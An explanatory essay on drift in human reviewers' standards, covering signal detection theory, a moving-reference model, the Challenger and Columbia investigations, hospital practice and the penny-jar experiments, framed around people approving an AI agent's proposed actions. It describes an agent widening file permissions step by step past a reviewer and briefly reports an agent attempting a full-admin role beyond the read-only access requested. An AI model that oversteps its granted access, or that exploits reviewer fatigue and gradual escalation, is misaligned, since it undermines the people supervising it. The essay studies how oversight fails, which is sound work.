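# Normalization of deviance and drift in human reviewers' standards

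## What it means for a reviewer's standard to drift

Drift is a change in a reviewer's standard, over a long series of judgements, that nobody decided to make. A reviewer is a person who accepts or rejects items one after another, such as exam essays, X-rays, a company's accounts, or the actions an AI agent proposes to take on a computer. The standard is the point beyond which that person rejects an item. Several fields have their own names for drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes organisations that come to accept departures from their own rules, while examination boards speak of rater drift. For someone supervising an AI agent, the kind that matters most is when the standard slips a little at each step, always in the same direction.

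File permissions are a simple example. On Linux and similar systems, three digits set what a file's owner, the users in its group and everybody else can do with it. According to Arch Linux's *CHMOD(1)*, each digit is the sum of 4 for permission to read, 2 to write and 1 to execute. Suppose that a payment service's settings file starts at 600, so that only its owner can read or change it, and that the team's rule is to keep it private. An agent working on the service proposes 640, so that a monitoring tool in the same group can read the file. The person in charge approves. Later the agent proposes 644 because a test under another account failed, then 664 because a colleague's script has to update a value, then 666 because the test account has to do the same. Each request adds one permission and comes with a reason, but by the end any user of the machine can change the settings.

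The claim to be tested is that the same person would have refused a single request to go from 600 to 666. Each change was small, but the cumulative departure, meaning the distance between the latest step and the original rule, grew. The four approvals can be checked in the log, but the log can't establish that the reviewer would have refused the single request.

Agents also ask for too much in a single request, which is easier to catch. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a session in which a user wanted read-only access to billing and the company's agent, Claude, tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check compared the user's request with Claude's action and caught the mismatch. In the permissions case, by contrast, no single prompt shows both 600 and 666. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists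 hidden, delayed and fragmented cues among the things that degrade monitoring, and here the cues are split across prompts that may be hours apart.

### Five explanations for the same log

Imagine stopping the reviewer just after the fourth approval and asking about it. Quite different answers are possible.

The reviewer may know exactly what changed and think it minor, because 666 is only one permission wider than 664. In that case the reviewer now compares each step with the last few steps instead of with the rule. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, call this the "induction mechanism", a name they take from earlier work by Tenbrunsel and Messick. People judge new conduct against past conduct, so they accept whatever differs only slightly from the past.

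Or the reviewer may not know that anything changed, because the digits looked much as they had before. Gino and Bazerman connect this possibility with vision research in which people miss gradual changes. A reviewer who misses a change and one who sees it and accepts it will leave identical logs, but a display that highlights the change would help only the first.

A third kind of answer is that the reviewer had stopped reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. It doesn't depend on the steps being small, since someone who clicks through without reading would approve a jump from 600 to 666 just as readily.

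The reviewer may also approve out of commitment to an earlier decision. They may see the problem clearly and still approve 666, because refusing it after agreeing to 664 for much the same reason would be awkward and would amount to admitting a mistake.

A reviewer may relax a standard because they have learned something relevant, such as that the machine has only one user or that the file contains test data. If they say so, they have changed the standard by decision, which falls outside the definition of drift. The cases are harder when the reviewer has learned only that nothing has gone wrong yet, which is weaker evidence than it feels. Even if each step had a nearly 6% chance of causing harm, a run of 50 harmless steps would still occur one time in twenty. The steps also aren't all similar, so the safety of 640 permissions is very little evidence that 666 is safe. Automated reviewers can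 read too much into precedent too. Anthropic lists among its approval classifier's mistakes cases where it treated the fact that a similar action had gone through earlier as consent, although "one approval isn't a pattern".

Drift can make a reviewer stricter or more lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, count any change in scoring between two occasions as drift, in either direction. The usual check is to have the same answers scored again later. Rescoring can show that a change took place, but finding the cause from scores alone is much harder. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested statistical procedures on simulated ratings. They could usefully classify several kinds of aberrant rater, but the chance of detecting either practice or fatigue was more than even only when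 the effect was very large.

### A laxer reviewer and a less able one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, offers a way to divide these explanations. It starts from the hit rate, which here is the share of bad steps that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good steps that the reviewer flags. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on the oversight of AI recommendations, counts hits and false alarms the same way.

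The theory supposes that every step leaves the reviewer with some impression of how bad it is. Good steps leave impressions scattered around one average, bad steps around a higher one, and the two scatters overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages, in units of the standard deviation of the scatter. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

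d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A reviewer who flags 84% of bad steps and 16% of good ones has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0, since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The table compares this reviewer with four others.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Equally able, laxer | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Equally able, stricter | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
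| Less able, no laxer | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Starting case, but approves half the steps unread | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The laxer reviewer misses half of the bad steps and yet can tell good from bad as well as before. What changed is how much evidence of trouble it takes to provoke a rejection. The less able reviewer has kept the cut-off at the midpoint and really does confuse the two kinds of step. The remedies differ accordingly, since better tools for seeing what a command does would help the less able reviewer and might do little for the laxer one. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual reason is a change in response bias, which means that the cut-off has moved, and the remedies that follow from this would fail if sensitivity were to blame. (The vocabulary can mislead. Signal detection theory calls a high cut-off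 "conservative", because it yields few "yes" answers. When "yes" means "reject this step", the conservative reviewer is the permissive one.)

Accuracy alone will not reveal the difference and can even favor the wrong reviewer. If one step in a hundred is bad, the starting reviewer judges about 84% of all steps correctly and the laxer one about 97%, because almost every step deserves approval. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies of AI-assisted decisions, which is that measuring accuracy and agreement with the AI does not show whether a system's design has shifted the user's evidence threshold. Some of the shift may also be reasonable. A high cut-off avoids many pointless interruptions when bad steps are rare and easy to undo, but that does not justify it when one bad step exposes a payment system.

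In these terms, a moved reference point, commitment and honest learning are all changes in the criterion, while failure to notice a small change is a loss of sensitivity. Inattention appears as a change in both, as the last row of the table shows. A reviewer who approves every other step unread loses half of the hits and half of the false alarms, so the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a laxer criterion, even though the reviewer's judgement and cut-off are unchanged on the steps they do read.

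According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal with equal variance. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no decisions alone. Reviewers who approve nearly everything may never reject a good step, which gives them a false-alarm rate of zero, for which z is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. The more serious problem in practice is that a study may count only how many bad steps reviewers catch. Without the false-alarm rate, it is impossible to distinguish a laxer reviewer from a less able one, however large the sample.

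### A reference point that follows the steps

This simple model illustrates how a reviewer's reference point moves. Its numbers are chosen for convenience, and nobody has fitted it to real reviewers. Let x be how far the current step departs from the original rule, and let r be the reviewer's reference point, which starts at zero. The reviewer accepts the step if x − r is at most the tolerance T. After accepting, the reviewer moves r towards x by a fraction a of the gap between them.

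If a = 0.2, T = 5 and each step goes 0.8 further than the one before, the gap at the first step is 0.8, so the reviewer accepts it and moves r to 0.16. The second step is at 1.6, so the gap is 1.44, and at the third step the gap is 1.95. The gap keeps growing by smaller amounts and approaches 4. Because 4 is below the tolerance of 5, the reviewer never rejects a step. After 50 steps the cumulative departure is 40, eight times T. A reviewer with the same tolerance who keeps r at zero accepts step 6, at 4.8, and rejects step 7, at 5.6.

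The reviewer with the moving reference has kept a tolerance of 5, but their standard has changed because the reference point has moved. By step 50 it is at about 36, so they would now accept anything up to about 41, where the limit was once 5. If asked whether they had become more lenient, they could say no and be right about every comparison they had made, since each one used the same tolerance.

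If the departure grows faster, by 1.2 per step, the reviewer eventually rejects. The gap approaches 6 and crosses the tolerance at step 9, when the departure is 10.8. The reviewer with the fixed reference would have stopped the series at step 5.

The general condition takes two lines. Write s for the growth per step. Each new step adds s to the gap, and the reviewer's adjustment has just removed a fraction a of the old gap, so

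new gap = (1 − a) × old gap + s.

The gap levels off at s/a, where s equals a times the gap. Because the gap starts lower and rises toward that value, it never exceeds T as long as s/a is at most T. The reviewer therefore keeps accepting indefinitely only if growth per step is at most a × T, which is 1 in the example. This condition doesn't limit the total departure, so a slow enough series can go any distance. The fraction a matters as much as the tolerance does. A reviewer who adapts quickly to recent steps is easier to lead away from the original standard than one who adapts slowly, even if both would reject the same sudden jump.

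A small change in the assumptions can end the series, though. If the reviewer gives the original rule a weight of just one tenth, the comparison is with 0.9r instead of r. With growth of 0.8, the series then ends at step 19, at a departure of 15.2, which is still three times the tolerance. Random error in judgement can also lead to rejections. If the reviewer's sense of the gap varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, a true gap of 4 will look larger than 5 about one time in six, and the reviewer will reject some proposals. Whether these rejections stop the drift or only delay it depends on what the agent proposes next.

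Under the moving-reference model, approving an agent's work also differs from marking exams. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, notes that some raters stay stable while the severity of others changes gradually. Uto models this as a random walk, in which a rater's severity in each period equals their severity in the previous period plus a random change. The change is as likely to go up as down, its typical size differs from rater to rater, and it doesn't depend on the essays. In the moving-reference model, the items themselves shift the standard. An agent's actions can do this in a way that a shuffled pile of essays cannot, because each action starts from the state left by the last approved one.

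### Why the same step must arrive by two routes

The log doesn't contain the refusal needed to support the claim of drift, but an experiment can provide one. In a gradual-versus-abrupt comparison, two groups judge the same final step. One group reaches it gradually, and the other reaches it by a sudden jump after a series of unobjectionable steps. Gino and Bazerman illustrate this with an accountant who audits a large client. In one version, the client's statements are sound for three years, but in the fourth they stretch the law and in places break it. In the other, the client begins to stretch the law in the second year, goes a bit further in the third, and reaches the same conduct in the fourth. If accountants sign the fourth year's statements more readily in the gradual version, the statements can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both versions.

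The results of that paper need separate scrutiny. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from, has a page on it. The logic of the design is sound even if the data prove unreliable.

In the model, a reviewer with a moving reference accepts a step of 40 at the end of the slow series, where the gap from the reference is 4, but rejects the same step after 49 steps at zero, where the gap is 40. A reviewer who holds to the original rule rejects it both times, and one who has stopped reading accepts it both times. Only a reviewer whose judgement depends on what the earlier steps were will treat the two cases differently. Tiredness also grows over a series, but it can't explain the difference as long as both groups have judged the same number of steps.

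Honest learning is also a poor explanation if the experimenter reveals no outcomes during the task. Gino and Bazerman gave participants no feedback until the end, so nobody could discover during the task that a departure did no harm. Participants could learn how far to trust the source, but the group that met a sudden jump had better grounds for trust because it had seen only sound work before the jump. Learned trust would therefore make that group more accepting, which is the opposite of what the claim about drift predicts.

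A moved reference point, an unnoticed change or commitment to earlier approvals could each still explain a difference between the groups. An experimenter can distinguish them by adding to the basic design. Printing the original rule beside the final step should undo a moved reference point. Asking people afterwards what had changed can test whether they noticed. To test for commitment, the experimenter can bring in a new reviewer who has read the history but approved none of it, and so has no earlier decisions to be consistent with.

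Simpler designs cannot replace the comparison between reviewers who approach the final step gradually and reviewers who don't. A rejection rate that falls over time may only mean that the agent has improved. Showing reviewers the same known bad step early and late in a series rules out that explanation, but a late miss could equally be due to tiredness or drift. If the two groups reject the final step equally often, the gradual approach made no difference, even if both groups accepted many bad steps.

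## Case histories: Challenger, Columbia and hospital practice

The best-known evidence for drift comes from accident investigations, above all that of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. NASA and Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging the seals in these joints, and they had kept flying the shuttle.

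According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, early press coverage had led Vaughan to expect misconduct. She reviewed 160 interviews from the official investigation, conducted others herself and worked from 122,000 pages of NASA material. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, has two chapters on the normalization of deviance, one covering 1981–84 and the other 1985. She concluded that the people who worked most closely on the joint had come to accept, flight by flight, signs that an outsider would have called a warning as normal.

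### The O-ring record

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each field joint, where two segments met. The primary ring was supposed to hold back the gas, the secondary ring was its backup, and putty shielded both from the heat. Another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn part of them away, so the original rule in this case was that gas would not reach them.

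Doubts about the joint predate the first flight. In a 1977 pressure test the metal parts bent away from each other, which loosened their grip on the rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable", but Thiokol's engineers didn't think the test showed a serious problem. In 1980 NASA put the joint in category 1R, for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which have a backup. Further tests persuaded managers at Marshall that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had bent, and in December 1982 they moved it to category 1, for parts without a backup. The joint no longer met NASA's requirement that such systems survive a single failure. Headquarters waived the requirement on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

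The damage in flight, as the Commission recorded it, includes these cases:

| Flight | Launch | Damage | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inch deep on a primary ring in a field joint | Left it out of the next flight's top-level review |
| 41-B | February 1984 | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Accepted some erosion on future flights |
| 51-C | January 1985 | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Called the condition acceptable |
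| 51-B | April 1985 | A nozzle joint's primary ring lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and its secondary ring lost 0.032 inch | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| 61-A | October 1985 | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and nozzle erosion | Left it out of the next flight's top-level review |

The reasoning after 41-B set the pattern for later decisions. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with a simulated 0.095 inch of erosion had still held pressure. On the basis of this margin of about 5%, reviewers at the top-level review of March 1984 approved the next flight, 41-C, while accepting that some erosion might occur. They were now judging how much rubber the gas removed instead of whether it reached the rings.

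A year later that decision had become a precedent. After 51-C, which flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest yet, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperature made it more likely that gas would get past the primary ring. For NASA's top-level review on 21 February 1985, the briefing was reduced to a single chart, which listed the risk as acceptable, cited the 41-C review and omitted temperature. Anyone relying on the chart would have judged 51-C against the previous year's exception to the design rule rather than the rule itself.

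The nozzle damage on 51-B, at 0.171 inch, far exceeded the predicted maximum, which engineers had by then lowered to 0.070. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed the launch constraint and then waived it for each later flight. He told the Commission that the constraint required him to check whether new damage was still within NASA's experience. When a commissioner suggested that his criteria for flying had gone up along with the damage, Mulloy agreed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why a failed prediction for the nozzle joint hadn't made him doubt the one for the field joint. He answered that engineers attributed the nozzle damage to a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. The field joints were already tested at 200, and the nozzle joints would now be too.

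This was a real engineering argument, as were most of the others, but it had a flaw that both organisations knew about. The stronger leak test blew holes in the putty, and gas jets came through them to the rings. Before January 1984, when the field-joint test went up to 200 psi, inspectors had found one field-joint anomaly in nine flights. Afterwards, more than half of all missions had one. The stronger test therefore caused much of the increase in damage, independently of anyone's willingness to accept it.

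The O-ring damage did not get steadily worse. The deepest erosion ever found on a field joint's primary O-ring was also the first, on the shuttle's second flight. After mission 51-C, six flights in a row returned with no field joint damage. Managers' tolerance for damage grew more steadily. They accepted erosion of the primary ring, then gas getting past it, and then a nozzle joint in which the primary had failed and the secondary had begun to burn.

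### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening they held a teleconference with NASA. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data didn't change the reasons for flying. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Its senior manager, Jerry Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

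The engineers saw this launch as a large step, not the last small one in the series. They had lived with erosion for years but refused a drop of more than twenty degrees in a single launch. The theory predicts roughly this, that people whose reference point has moved will still balk at a jump. Their limit of 53°F also shows where the reference point had moved, because it came from the coldest flight so far, which also had the worst soot. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, told the Commission that he had taken his main chart unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington, where it had set out the rationale for continuing to fly.

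The burden of proof also shifted. In a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that the booster was safe. Lund testified that this time Thiokol tried to prove it would fail, and couldn't. He said it took him several days to notice that the burden had switched. The default answer changed from no to yes in one evening, without anyone announcing it, rather than through the gradual movement of a cut-off.

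Although better evidence was available, managers looking at temperature that night compared only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Commission found a pattern when it included the undamaged flights. Three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, compared with all four at 63°F or below.

### Misjudgement or misconduct

Vaughan explains the history by three causes that worked together. The first is how a group of colleagues learned to read the evidence. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that warnings arrived mixed with reassurance, because a flight with less damage or none often followed a damaged one. Some warnings looked weak because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as Florida's cold spell of January 1985. Others came so often that they became routine, and engineers took the repeating pattern as a sign that the machine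 was behaving as predicted.

Her second cause is what she calls a culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for money and on a launch schedule to justify it, so meeting the schedule and controlling costs had become part of what counted as doing the job well. NASA did stop flights to fix clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but not to fully study an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. She doesn't claim that managers sacrificed lives to meet deadlines.

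The third cause is structural secrecy, by which she means that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even if nobody conceals it. Senior officials in the readiness reviews relied on the project engineers for their facts. Each level built on the conclusions of the level below, so the reviews mostly repeated the first judgement, when they should have offered several independent chances to object.

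The rival account is that people knew what they were doing. Boisjoly himself takes this view in *Ethical Decisions*, where he calls the private meeting of Thiokol's managers an "unethical decision-making forum". The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. At about 11:30 that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the argument that had just ended. He later said that it was a matter for his own level, which had settled it.

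NASA's staff had not followed all the rules, although Vaughan writes that they believed they had and so felt sure they had done everything possible for safety. NASA's procedures required managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but the Commission found that the officials there apparently never learned of the O-ring constraint. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem while Thiokol's own engineers were still trying to solve it. Thiokol's Brian Russell, who wrote the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it."

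Thiokol and Marshall probably weren't hiding the danger, since they described it in writing to NASA headquarters. In an August 1985 briefing, they listed every earlier instance of damage to the seals and called the lack of a good backup in the field joint "most critical", but still concluded that it was safe to fly. Headquarters did not ground the shuttle. Michael Weeks, who had signed the 1983 waiver, recalled that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the program. Boisjoly, who had warned in July 1985 of a catastrophe, testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

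Vaughan's account fits the record from 1981 to early 1985 much better than the other does, because the acceptances came with calculations, signatures and reasons that the people giving them evidently believed. It fits less well from July 1985 on, when a manager repeatedly waived a launch constraint he had imposed himself. On the night before the launch, several people saw the danger and said so, and others overruled them. A group may drift for years and then give in to a customer when someone objects. The early drift would still matter, because it had left the objectors without a limit that anyone else accepted.

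Vaughan probably goes too far when she says that everyone at NASA knew about the seal problem and its history. Milton Silveira, the agency's chief engineer, told the Commission that he would have insisted on a redesign had he known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup. But his ignorance is also an example of what she calls structural secrecy.

### Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the foam's history in Vaughan's terms. The original design made no allowance for a foam debris problem, yet foam came off on almost all flights, according to the Board's findings, reprinted in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident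 Investigation Board Findings*. It came off the left bipod ramp, one part of the tank, on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

Repairing the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles was routine, and NASA had budgeted for it from the start, so engineers came to treat foam damage as ordinary maintenance. They classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. The Board compares that experience to an elastic waistband because it stretched to include each larger anomaly. In October 2002, on flight STS-112, a large piece of ramp foam damaged a ring on one of the boosters. Managers had formally classed every earlier loss of ramp foam as an in-flight anomaly. This time they made it an "action" item due after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

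The Board also describes how NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal balls in a fuel-line support, faults with an obvious connection to losing a shuttle. NASA was lax about other faults under the same budget and schedule, so production pressure alone can't explain the laxity. The pressure seems to have weakened standards mainly for ambiguous faults, where past success could be mistaken for evidence of safety.

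Columbia is a weaker replication of Challenger than it seems, because Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board as a researcher and writer, and the Board compared its own evidence with her findings on the first accident. The resemblance may be real, but the Board did not reach its view independently of her work. The histories also differ in ways that matter for a claim about small steps. The Board found no paper trail of growing concern about foam like the one that Thiokol's engineers left. The STS-112 strike also came ten years after the last known loss of ramp foam, so its reviewers were hardly taking the next small step in a continuous series.

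Even official investigators can make a record look tidier than it was. To show that NASA downgraded risks before both accidents, the Board writes that the booster joint was raised to category 1 and later lowered to 1R. The Commission, working from the documents of 1980 and 1982, gives the opposite order, with 1R first and then the stricter category 1. It found that several documents kept using the 1R label long after the change. People carried on as if the formal rating hadn't become stricter, which was also a failure but doesn't look like a steady downgrading.

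### Hospitals

The idea moved into medicine quickly, and by 2005 AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, was recommending *The Challenger Launch Decision* to hospital staff. Its 2005 entry on the book describes normalization of deviance as a culture in which people minimize, explain away or dismiss unwelcome test results. John Banja's 2010 article *The Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare Delivery* gave the idea its best-known medical form. It draws on cases and on the reasons clinicians give for breaking rules, such as that a rule is inefficient or that breaking it helps the patient.

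Hospital cases are somewhat different from those at NASA, where hardware departed from its specification and people reinterpreted the result. In hospitals, clinicians themselves usually depart from the rule, often knowingly. A nurse who silences an alarm because it goes off falsely all day may have drifted from a strict standard, or may have thought the rule was bad from the first day and so never held that standard.

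Counting broken rules doesn't distinguish drift from steady non-compliance. If observers find that staff skip a required check 30% of the time, the rate could have been 30% on the day the hospital introduced the check. Counting accident reports that mention a skipped check is even less informative, because nobody files a report about the many skipped checks after which the patient was fine. To show drift, observers would have to follow the same staff from the start, recording every occasion on which the rule applied and how far staff departed from it each time.

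### A lucky success as evidence

One step in the process Vaughan describes, the idea that each safe landing made the next risk look smaller, doesn't depend on case histories. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared the process to Russian roulette, in which a player survives one turn and decides that the next must be safer. The Columbia board objects that this is hindsight, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, and NASA's managers didn't think it was. The objection is fair about the managers' motives, but Feynman's point about inference still holds, because surviving one risk doesn't make the next one smaller.

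On the night before the launch, Mulloy reminded his colleagues that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch criteria. A run of harmless outcomes is weaker evidence than it sounds, and none of those flights had been as cold as the one he was defending.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how near misses affect judgement. In one experiment, participants assessed a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. The manager's decisions were the same in each version, but participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission had failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Those who had learned that the rover had come through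 earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Because the experimenters chose who received that information, differences between people or organisations can't explain the result, as they might in an accident history.

The experiments cover only that link. Participants in the rover task made one decision about one stated risk, so the results show that a lucky past makes people more willing to accept a fixed danger, but not that they will go on to accept larger and larger ones.

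### What an accident record leaves out

Challenger and Columbia became case histories because they ended in disaster. Other engineering groups have presumably accepted a small anomaly, then a slightly larger one, and been right because the part was stronger than its designers had thought. Others presumably drifted just as far and were lucky. Commissions of inquiry don't investigate either kind of group. Similarly, Vaughan notes that after Columbia was lost, people focused on the negatives and tended to overlook the mistakes that NASA's post-Challenger reforms had prevented.

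Studying only organisations that had accidents repeats the error the Challenger managers made when they judged the effect of temperature from only the flights with O-ring damage. They couldn't tell whether cold made a difference because they left out the undamaged flights. Nobody can say how much accepting anomalies adds to the danger, or how often gradual acceptance goes too far, without also studying organisations that accepted anomalies and had no accident.

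Hindsight also affects which events an account includes. An investigator who knows that an O-ring failed can pick the O-ring decisions out of thousands and arrange them in sequence. At the time, they were scattered among many other anomalies, since the shuttle was in effect an experimental vehicle and came back from every mission with something wrong. As with the log of file permissions, the record contains no refusal, because no one in 1981 asked NASA's managers whether they would fly with a primary ring that had failed and a secondary ring that had begun to burn.

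The drift at NASA also involved dozens of people over more than four years, with written reviews before each flight, and some of them changed jobs during that time. Mulloy took charge of the boosters in November 1982, a year after the first erosion, so part of the change in standard may have come from newcomers who inherited a precedent. One person approving an agent's actions has no chain of command in which a warning can get lost, and no predecessor from whom to inherit a precedent.

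Several of these mechanisms can also affect a single reviewer, though. A reviewer can treat the last approval as the rule, as NASA did when the 51-C chart cited the 41-C review, and can take a run of harmless outcomes as proof of safety. A reviewer may also slide from asking whether an action is safe to asking whether there is any proof that it isn't, as happened the night before Challenger's launch. Structural secrecy has a counterpart when a reviewer reads only the agent's summary of what it wants to do. That reviewer depends on the agent for facts, much as senior NASA officials depended on the project's engineers. The difference in pace could make drift more or less likely. A reviewer with a few seconds for each decision has less time to notice a trend than NASA had between flights, but also less time to build an elaborate case for ignoring it.

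## Experiments that compare a gradual decline with a sudden one

Unlike accident records, an experiment can include a second group that meets the same final step without the gradual approach. Gino and Bazerman ran four such experiments with photographs of jars of pennies, and presented them as the first empirical test of the slippery slope in ethical judgement. In each one, people who saw the estimates rise gradually approved far more false ones than people who saw a sudden jump. Bazerman has since disowned the paper. What the experiments measured still matters, because some of their weaknesses would remain even if the data were sound.

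### The penny jars

Seventy-six people, most of them students, took part in Study 1. They practiced on three pictures of jars of money, with the true amounts given, and then completed three phases of 16 rounds. In the first phase they guessed how much money each jar held. In the other two they acted as approvers, who saw a picture of a jar with an estimate below it and either signed a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was accurate to within 10% or pressed "NO".

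The comparison came in the second phase, where the jars always held about $10 and the experimenter supplied the estimates. For half of the participants, the estimates were right for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 in round 11 and stayed there. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, reaching $13.59 in round 10 and $14.02 in round 11. From round 11 on, both groups saw identical estimates. The gradual group's estimates had first exceeded the permitted margin in round 4, when a jar holding $10.01 came with an estimate of $11.21.

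Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. The computer checked one estimate in ten at random and fined approvers $5 if they had approved one that was more than 10% off. Gino and Bazerman meant this to resemble the position of an auditor, who has reason to please the client but may get caught. But approvers gained little by knowingly approving a false estimate. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, against an average fine of 50 cents if it was false, so someone certain it was false gained 6 cents on average. At $12, the same person would have lost 2 cents. Someone who gave the $14 estimate an even chance of being right could expect to gain 31 cents, so the scheme mostly paid people to approve estimates they were unsure about.

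Over rounds 11 to 16, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the abrupt group 24%. That is 3.11 approvals out of six against 1.45, a gap of about 0.86 standard deviations. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's d and usually count anything above 0.8 as large. (It is a distance between groups of people, whereas the d' of signal detection theory is a distance between good and bad steps.)

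The other studies also used jars but changed the task or the pay. The rates below cover rounds 11 to 16, except in Study 2, where people acted as approvers only up to round 12.

| Study | People | What approvers earned | Approval, gradual | Approval, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of approved estimates, less fines | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | The same | 56% | 32% |
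| 3, without incentives | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

In Study 2, participants estimated the last four jars themselves. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the gradual increase had apparently raised people's beliefs about how much the jars held, but not by enough to explain the approvals. A person can honestly call $14 accurate to within 10% only if they think the jar holds at least $12.73. In round 13, the gradual group's estimates averaged $11.38, with a standard deviation of $1.70. If the estimates were normally distributed, about a fifth of the group believed the jar held that much, yet 59% had approved $14 one round earlier. Even a fifth may be too high, because participants earned 8% of any estimate that fell within 10% of the truth, which gave them a reason to estimate high.

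Study 3 removed the financial incentive for half of the participants. Without it, participants approved less often overall, but the gradual group still approved about twice as often as the abrupt group, so the incentive can't be the whole explanation. Gino and Bazerman also looked for signs that people had failed to notice the climb. The gradual group spent less time on each decision, 5.6 seconds compared with 7.4 for the abrupt group. Participants then completed 12 word fragments, such as one beginning "FR" that could become "fraud" or "fruit". The gradual group produced fewer words related to unethical behaviour, an average of 0.96 compared with 1.34 for the abrupt group.

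These measures are too indirect to show that people were unaware of the change. A sudden jump may make people think of cheating even if everyone in the gradual group has noticed the increase, and a person who has already decided to go along with inflated estimates will also decide quickly. Asking people whether they had noticed the change would have been more informative, but the closing questionnaire in Study 1 covered gender, status and age.

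Study 4, in which approving a false estimate could only lose money, comes closest to the position of a reviewer who wants to get each decision right. The gradual group still made more mistakes, although it correctly rejected about four estimates in five.

### Weak points in the design

By round 11, the abrupt group had spent ten rounds seeing jars with correct estimates, which is good practice at recognizing $10 worth of pennies. The gradual group had seen three estimates within the margin and seven outside it. The groups therefore differed in how well they knew the jars as well as in whether the estimates became wrong gradually or suddenly, and better knowledge alone would have led the abrupt group to reject more. If the effect of gradual change depends on reviewers being unsure of the facts, it might disappear when they check a file's permissions, because anyone can compare 666 with a written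 rule of 600.

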